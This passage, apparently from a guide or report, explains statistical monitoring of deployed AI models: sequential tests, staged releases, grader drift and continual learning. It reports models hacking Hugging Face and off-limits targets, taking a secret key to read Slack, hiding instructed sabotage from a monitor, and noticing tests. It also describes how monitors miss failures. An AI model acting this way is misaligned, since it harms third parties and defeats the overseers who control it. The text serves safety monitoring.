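Take the earlier example of a chatbot with a new calendar feature. The forecast was 10 failures per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 59.5 because the model failed on 1% of calendar requests. A sequential test on a random sample of all replies would need to grade about 8,000 of them to raise an alarm at α = 0.01. If a novelty detector has already picked out the calendar requests, the developer can grade a random sample of those alone. Two failures will then usually be enough, which takes about 200 replies. (The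 sample should contain only conversations that arrived after the detector picked out the group. Otherwise, the developer may count the same oddity twice.)

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the forecasts, graders and alarm levels before release.
2. Release the new system to a small share of users.
3. Grade live replies in the same way as simulated ones.
4. When an alarm goes off, find the cause.
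5. Pause the rollout, limit the system, repair it or restore the old version.
6. Add the incident to the next simulation.

These steps cover only functionality monitoring, so developers need other methods to track a system's security or its effects on society.

### Plans made before release

The developer should decide in advance what will trigger each alarm and how to respond when it goes off. Without a plan, people have to weigh conflicting evidence under pressure, as OpenAI did when its testers had doubts about GPT-4o but the A/B results were good.

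A sequential test makes it easy to set several levels of evidence for action. When the evidence reaches 20, someone reads the failures. At 100, the developer stops enlarging the release, and at 1,000 it restores the old version. If the failure rate is no higher than the test allows, the chances of ever reaching these levels are at most 5%, 1% and 0.1%. The developer can therefore take small, reversible steps on weak evidence and require stronger evidence for more disruptive ones.

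### A small release, measured in the same way

The first users should be a random sample. Volunteers may be more adventurous than other users, so their requests could produce a different failure rate even if the forecast is right for everyone else.

An early alarm has to rely on data from the first week after release, when many people may be trying out the new model. The developer can allow for this by making a separate forecast for that week from conversations recorded just after the previous launch.

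The graders must also stay the same. Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's scores on the older challenging-prompts test because OpenAI had changed its graders since publishing the originals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, warns for the same reason against directly comparing scores from different system cards. OpenAI had also expanded the kinds of misalignment it tracks in coding agents from 6 to 11. A developer who compared total flags before and after such a change would see an increase even if the agents behaved the same.

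### Reading the signals together

The table gives likely explanations for common combinations of signals. They are starting points for an investigation, since several causes can act at once.

| Failure rate | Inputs | Uncertainty | Likely causes | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above forecast | Familiar | Steady | Poor fidelity, a changed grader or changed right answers | Run the current grader on stored simulated replies |
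| Above forecast | Unfamiliar | Wider | A new use that the model handles badly | Grade the new group separately |
| As forecast | Unfamiliar | Wider | A harmless shift, or a grader that misses the new failure | Have people read replies from the new group |
| As forecast | Familiar | Wider | Changed settings, such as temperature, or faulty data | Compare the live and simulated settings |
| Below forecast | Familiar | Steady | A real improvement, missing labels or a broken grader | Test the grader on known failures |
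| As forecast | Familiar | Steady | An accurate forecast, or a failure that every signal misses | Have people grade a random sample |

Suppose the forecast is 20 failures per 100,000 replies, the live rate is 60 and the inputs look familiar. The developer runs the current grader on the stored simulated replies. If their failure rate is now also 60, the grader has changed. If it is still 20, the developer can replay live conversations in the simulated environment to separate fidelity error from a change in requests, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4.

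When inputs are unfamiliar but the measured failure rate is steady, the automated grader may be missing failures, so people need to read some of the replies. If they find no failures in 300 randomly chosen replies from the new group, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on that group's failure rate. That rules out a failure as common as the one in the calendar example, but not a rare one.

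### Testing one possible cause at a time

The same change in the data can have different causes, and a wrong guess about the cause can make an estimate of the failure rate worse than no estimate. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service whose model predicts which customers will cancel. One week, the recorded listening time falls. Customers may be listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel. Or the software that matches customers to their listening records may have failed and given the model zeros in place of the missing data, in which case customers are no more likely to cancel than before.

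The researchers simulated both problems and compared two existing methods for estimating the model's performance without knowing who had cancelled. Importance weighting, the reweighting used earlier for forecasts, assumes that the customers have changed. Optimal transport matches new records to similar old ones and, as used here, assumes that only the recording has changed. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of cancellations the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right.

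| What changed | Assuming performance stayed the same | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records went missing | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right, but when it was wrong, or both things had changed, the developer would have done better to assume that performance had stayed the same.

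Leest and colleagues therefore record what happens inside the data pipeline, such as which customers the software failed to match. They then reproduce the observed changes, separately and in combination, on older cases whose outcomes they know. From the results, they estimate current performance and how much each repair would improve it. In experiments that added artificial faults to real datasets, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates. But engineers can reproduce only the faults they can record.

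A chatbot's developer could use the same approach if live conversations suddenly look shorter. Users may be writing less, or a fault may be deleting the start of each conversation before the model receives it. To test for the fault, the developer can delete the start of some old conversations, replay them and see whether the failure rate rises as it has in live use.

### Allowing for errors in the forecast

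A test that treats the forecast as exact will eventually raise an alarm about even a slight underestimate. In the GPT-5.4 study, the forecast was too low for 12 of the 20 types of failure, but most of these underestimates were too small to justify withdrawing a model.

The developer can instead test whether the realised rate exceeds some multiple of the forecast. For calculator hacking, a developer who tolerates a tenfold error in the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 has to distinguish the realised rate of 35.2 from 17 instead. The logarithm of the evidence then grows on average by about

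[35.2 × ln(35.2/17) − (35.2 − 17)]/100,000 ≈ 0.000074

per reply, a tenth as fast as before. Reaching the threshold of 100 takes about 62,000 graded replies instead of 6,300.

| Tolerated error | Highest rate tolerated, per 100,000 | Approximate graded replies before an alarm | Average failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 6,300 | 2 |
| 2× | 3.4 | 9,100 | 3 |
| 5× | 8.5 | 20,000 | 7 |
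| 10× | 17 | 62,000 | 22 |
| 20× | 34 | 22,000,000 | 7,700 |

When the forecast is badly wrong, a moderate tolerance adds little grading, but a very large one makes the test useless because grading 22 million replies at 50,000 a day would take more than a year.

The errors in past forecasts are the best guide to how much error to tolerate. For forbidden content in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the worst underestimate that Williams and colleagues list was about fourfold. They forecast that GPT-5.2 would help with violent wrongdoing at a rate of 6.2 per 100,000, and later measured 24.9. A developer who therefore tolerated fivefold errors would have had good reason to raise an alarm about only one failure in GPT-5.4, calculator hacking. A twofold tolerance would have added four more: extremism, emotional reliance, fabricated facts and claims to have had experiences in the physical world.

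The tolerance should also depend on the harm. A developer might accept a fivefold error for needless requests for confirmation but not for sexual content involving minors. If even a twofold error is unacceptable, the developer has to grade more replies or improve the simulation.

### Variation from week to week

A failure rate can also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared the variation within each deployment with the change from one deployment to the next, leaving out GPT-5.4 because its data covered too short a period. For the median type of failure, the variation within a deployment was greater. Above the 75th percentile the pattern reversed, so the largest changes came between deployments.

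The comparison is hard to interpret because OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions and other settings during the deployments. Chance probably makes it harder too. The study used about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations from a little over seven weeks, or fewer than 30,000 a week. A failure with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about three times in an average week, but could easily appear once in one week and five times in the next.

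An alarm level based on a single week's records is likely to be too strict or too lax. A staged release offers a better comparison, because changes in what users ask affect the old and new models alike. The developer can grade both models' replies from the same week and check whether the new model's rate is higher than the old one's by the factor the simulation predicted.

Comparing ratios also cancels any bias that affects both simulated models equally. For hate speech, the simulated rate rose by a factor of 1.76 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and the live rate rose by a factor of 2.19. The predicted ratio was therefore off by a factor of about 1.25, while the predicted rate was off by a factor of 1.55. Across the nine types of forbidden content for which the paper gives both models' simulated rates, the median error was about 1.5× for the rate and 1.25× for the ratio, but the ratio was more accurate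 for four types and less accurate for another four.

### Testing many failures at once

A developer who tracks 20 types of failure runs 20 tests. If each test has a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 20%. This limit, called the union bound, holds even when the failures tend to occur together, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances.

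To keep the total at 1%, the developer can allow each test 0.05%, which raises its threshold from 100 to 2,000. For calculator hacking with a tenfold tolerance, the test then needs about 102,000 graded replies instead of about 62,000. Williams and colleagues similarly divided their 5% chance of missing a new failure among ten possible types.

The shares don't have to be equal. A developer could give half of the 1% to the most dangerous failure, so that its threshold rises only to 200, and divide the rest among the other 19 failures. Alarms for novelty and widening intervals also need a share.

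The correction matters less when a failure is common within a small group. Suppose a novelty detector finds 50 new groups of conversations, and one of them is the calendar requests. With 50 tests, the threshold for each is 5,000. The calendar test would then usually need three failures instead of two, which takes about 300 graded replies instead of 200.

### Harm before the alarm

If the developer grades every reply, the number of failures needed to trigger the alarm does not depend on traffic. With a tenfold tolerance, calculator hacking triggers it after about 22 failures whether the service sends a thousand replies a day or ten million, though the busier service reaches that number sooner.

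Large services usually grade only a sample. If the developer grades one reply in 200, users will encounter about 200 failures for each one that the grader sees. More failures occur between the alarm and the moment when someone stops the system. The expected total is

E/g + r × V × L

where E is the number of graded failures needed for an alarm, g is the share of replies graded, r is the failure rate, V is the number of replies a day and L is the lag in days.

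At 35.2 failures per 100,000 replies and ten million replies a day, a one-day lag means about 3,500 more failures. If the new model handles only 1% of the traffic, the same lag means about 35. The table also includes the failures that occur before the alarm, assuming a tenfold tolerance and a developer who can grade up to 50,000 replies a day.

| Share of traffic | Replies a day | Days until the alarm | Failures before the alarm | Failures during a one-day lag |
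|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000,000 | 1.2 | 4,400 | 3,500 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1.2 | 44 | 35 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 6.2 | 22 | 4 |

Starting with 1% of traffic prevents 99% of the failures without delaying the alarm, because the developer grades 50,000 replies a day either way. Going down to 0.1% helps much less, because the developer then has fewer than 50,000 replies a day to grade. The alarm takes five times as long and still requires 22 failures.

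The lag can be much shorter than a day. According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, a news report on OpenAI's internal coding agents, the company's monitor flags misaligned behaviour within 30 minutes. A 30-minute lag would allow about 73 more cases of calculator hacking at full traffic, and probably one or none at 1% of traffic. Someone still has to read the flag and decide what to do, which may take longer than producing the flag.

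### When one failure is too many

All of this assumes that the developer can accept a few failures before finding out about a problem. That makes sense for calculator hacking, but not for a failure that helps someone release a dangerous virus or permanently deletes a hospital's records, because the first one the developer sees would already be a disaster.

A small release may also give false reassurance about such failures. Suppose one reply in ten million leads to irreversible harm. A month-long trial with 100,000 replies a day produces three million replies, so there is about a 74% chance that the failure never occurs during the trial. After full release, with ten million replies a day, it would occur about once a day.

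Developers therefore need safeguards that act before the harm occurs. They can deny an agent access to important records, require a person's approval before it deletes anything, or have a second model check its commands. OpenAI's Codex, for example, blocks commands that a second model judges unsafe.

Approval rules reduce the risk of unwanted outcomes but do not remove it. OpenAI tested models in simulated workplaces designed to encourage mistakes such as unauthorised purchases. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before GPT-6 Astra, caused an unwanted outcome in 18.8% of tests, and in 8.0% when its instructions included a policy on when to ask for approval. The policy reduced Astra's rate from 3.4% to 3.0%. The tests were deliberately difficult, so these rates are not forecasts of how often such mistakes happen in ordinary work.

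### Adding incidents to the next simulation

After an alarm, the developer should save the conversation, the state of any tools and the model's reply, then write a grader for the failure if none exists. Replaying the saved incident shows whether a fix works in that case. OpenAI did this when it tested new safeguards on its long-running model. To forecast how often the failure will occur, the developer also has to run the grader on a random sample of ordinary conversations.

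It's easy to make the new test too narrow. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while attempting difficult hacking exercises. OpenAI then gave its models the hardest of these exercises and hid another prize in nearby software that they had no permission to attack. Sol, at its highest level of reasoning effort, mounted a substantial attack on that software 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI notes that this result does not show that Astra would respect every other boundary.

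A different test supports that caution. The UK's AI Security Institute simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise, such as trying to get harmful code accepted by a public software project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, so its behaviour on a real network might differ. But a developer who had repeated only the earlier test would have seen no problem.

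### The GPT-6 Astra release

OpenAI used several parts of this procedure before releasing Astra on 3 September 2026. The company required Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and restricted their use at first. Monitors covered all work in which Astra used tools, and could page people with the power to stop it.

OpenAI also simulated its employees' use of Astra as a coding agent. It used the same approach as for GPT-5.5, but ran both Astra and Sol on 54,218 past tasks. OpenAI's monitor graded any misalignment from 0 to 4, where level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one example, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat program, without asking permission.

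| Result of the simulation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at level 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks in which the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Astra received 53% fewer flags for severe misalignment. If the flags are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 69% fewer, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Neither model received a level 4 flag. However, Astra received more flags for searching for passwords and other credentials.

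The rise in test awareness calls for caution because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. The rate of test awareness was only 0.76% in the original tasks, which several models had carried out. OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model showed awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. This check is useful, but it can't account for suspicions that a model doesn't write down.

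OpenAI also repeated its test of the simulator's realism with Sol as the judge. Sol mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI considers this result more informative about test awareness than the comparison with the original tasks. But the test measures how well Sol could detect the simulation, not whether Astra suspected a test while working.

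The system card's alignment section reports that reasoning about grading or oversight was almost equally common in the simulation and in real use, which is some evidence that the simulation was realistic. It does not compare the forecast for severe misalignment with a rate from live use. OpenAI could make this comparison by applying the same monitor to employees' real tasks. If the forecast is 63 severe flags per 100,000 tasks and the true rate is twice that, a sequential test would need about 19,000 tasks to raise an alarm at α = 0.01.

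The forecast covers only use within OpenAI, and the company warns against treating it as a direct measure of safety for outside users. For those users, OpenAI relies more on live monitoring. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says the company checks for misalignment whenever Astra uses tools in its external deployment, at "significant compute cost". OpenAI based this monitoring on an internal system that sorts problems by priority and pages the security team only for the most urgent. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage and hide it, the model sometimes kept its actions from being rated most urgent.

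### Blind spots that the signals share

Several signals are much better than one if they miss different failures. If each of three signals misses 20% of failures, independently of the others, only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of failures get past all three. But if 10% of failures look like good replies to every grader and reviewer, the developer will miss at least 10%, however many signals there are.

By design, the forecast and the live measurement use the same grader, so both miss the failures it can't detect. When a model's written reasoning becomes less legible, graders that rely on it miss more failures in both simulation and live use.

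They may also leave out the same conversations. Williams and colleagues excluded attached files from both rates, so the rates could have agreed perfectly even if GPT-5.4 had often misread uploaded contracts.

Developers can look for these gaps by adding evidence that does not depend on the usual grader or sample. People can grade a small random sample that includes the excluded conversations, where privacy rules allow it. User complaints can also help, as they did after the GPT-4o update. Developers can measure how much the grader misses by mixing 100 known failures into the replies it grades. If the grader finds only 70, the measured rates for that type of failure are probably about 30% too low. This works only for failures that people already know how to recognise.

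### Systems that learn after release

So far, the model has stayed the same after release unless the developer updated it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) considers continual learning, in which a model keeps changing as people use it. Unlike a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, continual learning alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. According to the article, the most advanced models were not yet learning this way at scale.

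A forecast for this kind of model goes out of date even if users' requests never change. For example, when a coding assistant refuses to help with an attack, the user may reply that they are a security professional. Many such users are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from their satisfaction when it gives in, it may gradually refuse less often, even when the request is malicious.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may move from the version that developers tested, and retesting it automatically when it exceeds that limit. It also proposes keeping detailed logs of what the model has learned and separating the parts that keep it safe from the parts that learn, but notes that none of these ideas is fully developed. Frequent testing also has a risk, since a model that learns from its tests may get better at passing them without becoming safer.

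If a model keeps learning after release, the procedure for a fixed model needs two changes. The developer should periodically copy the current model, stop the copy from learning and replay a fixed set of conversations with it. The developer should also compare the results with those of the first released version, not just the previous version. If each update raises a failure rate by 2%, no single increase will look alarming, but the rate will have doubled after 35 updates.

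The developer should also keep the released version and, when an alarm goes off, run it and the current version on the same recent conversations. If only the current version has the higher failure rate, the likely cause is something it learned after release, and the developer may be able to use the logs to find which update to reverse.
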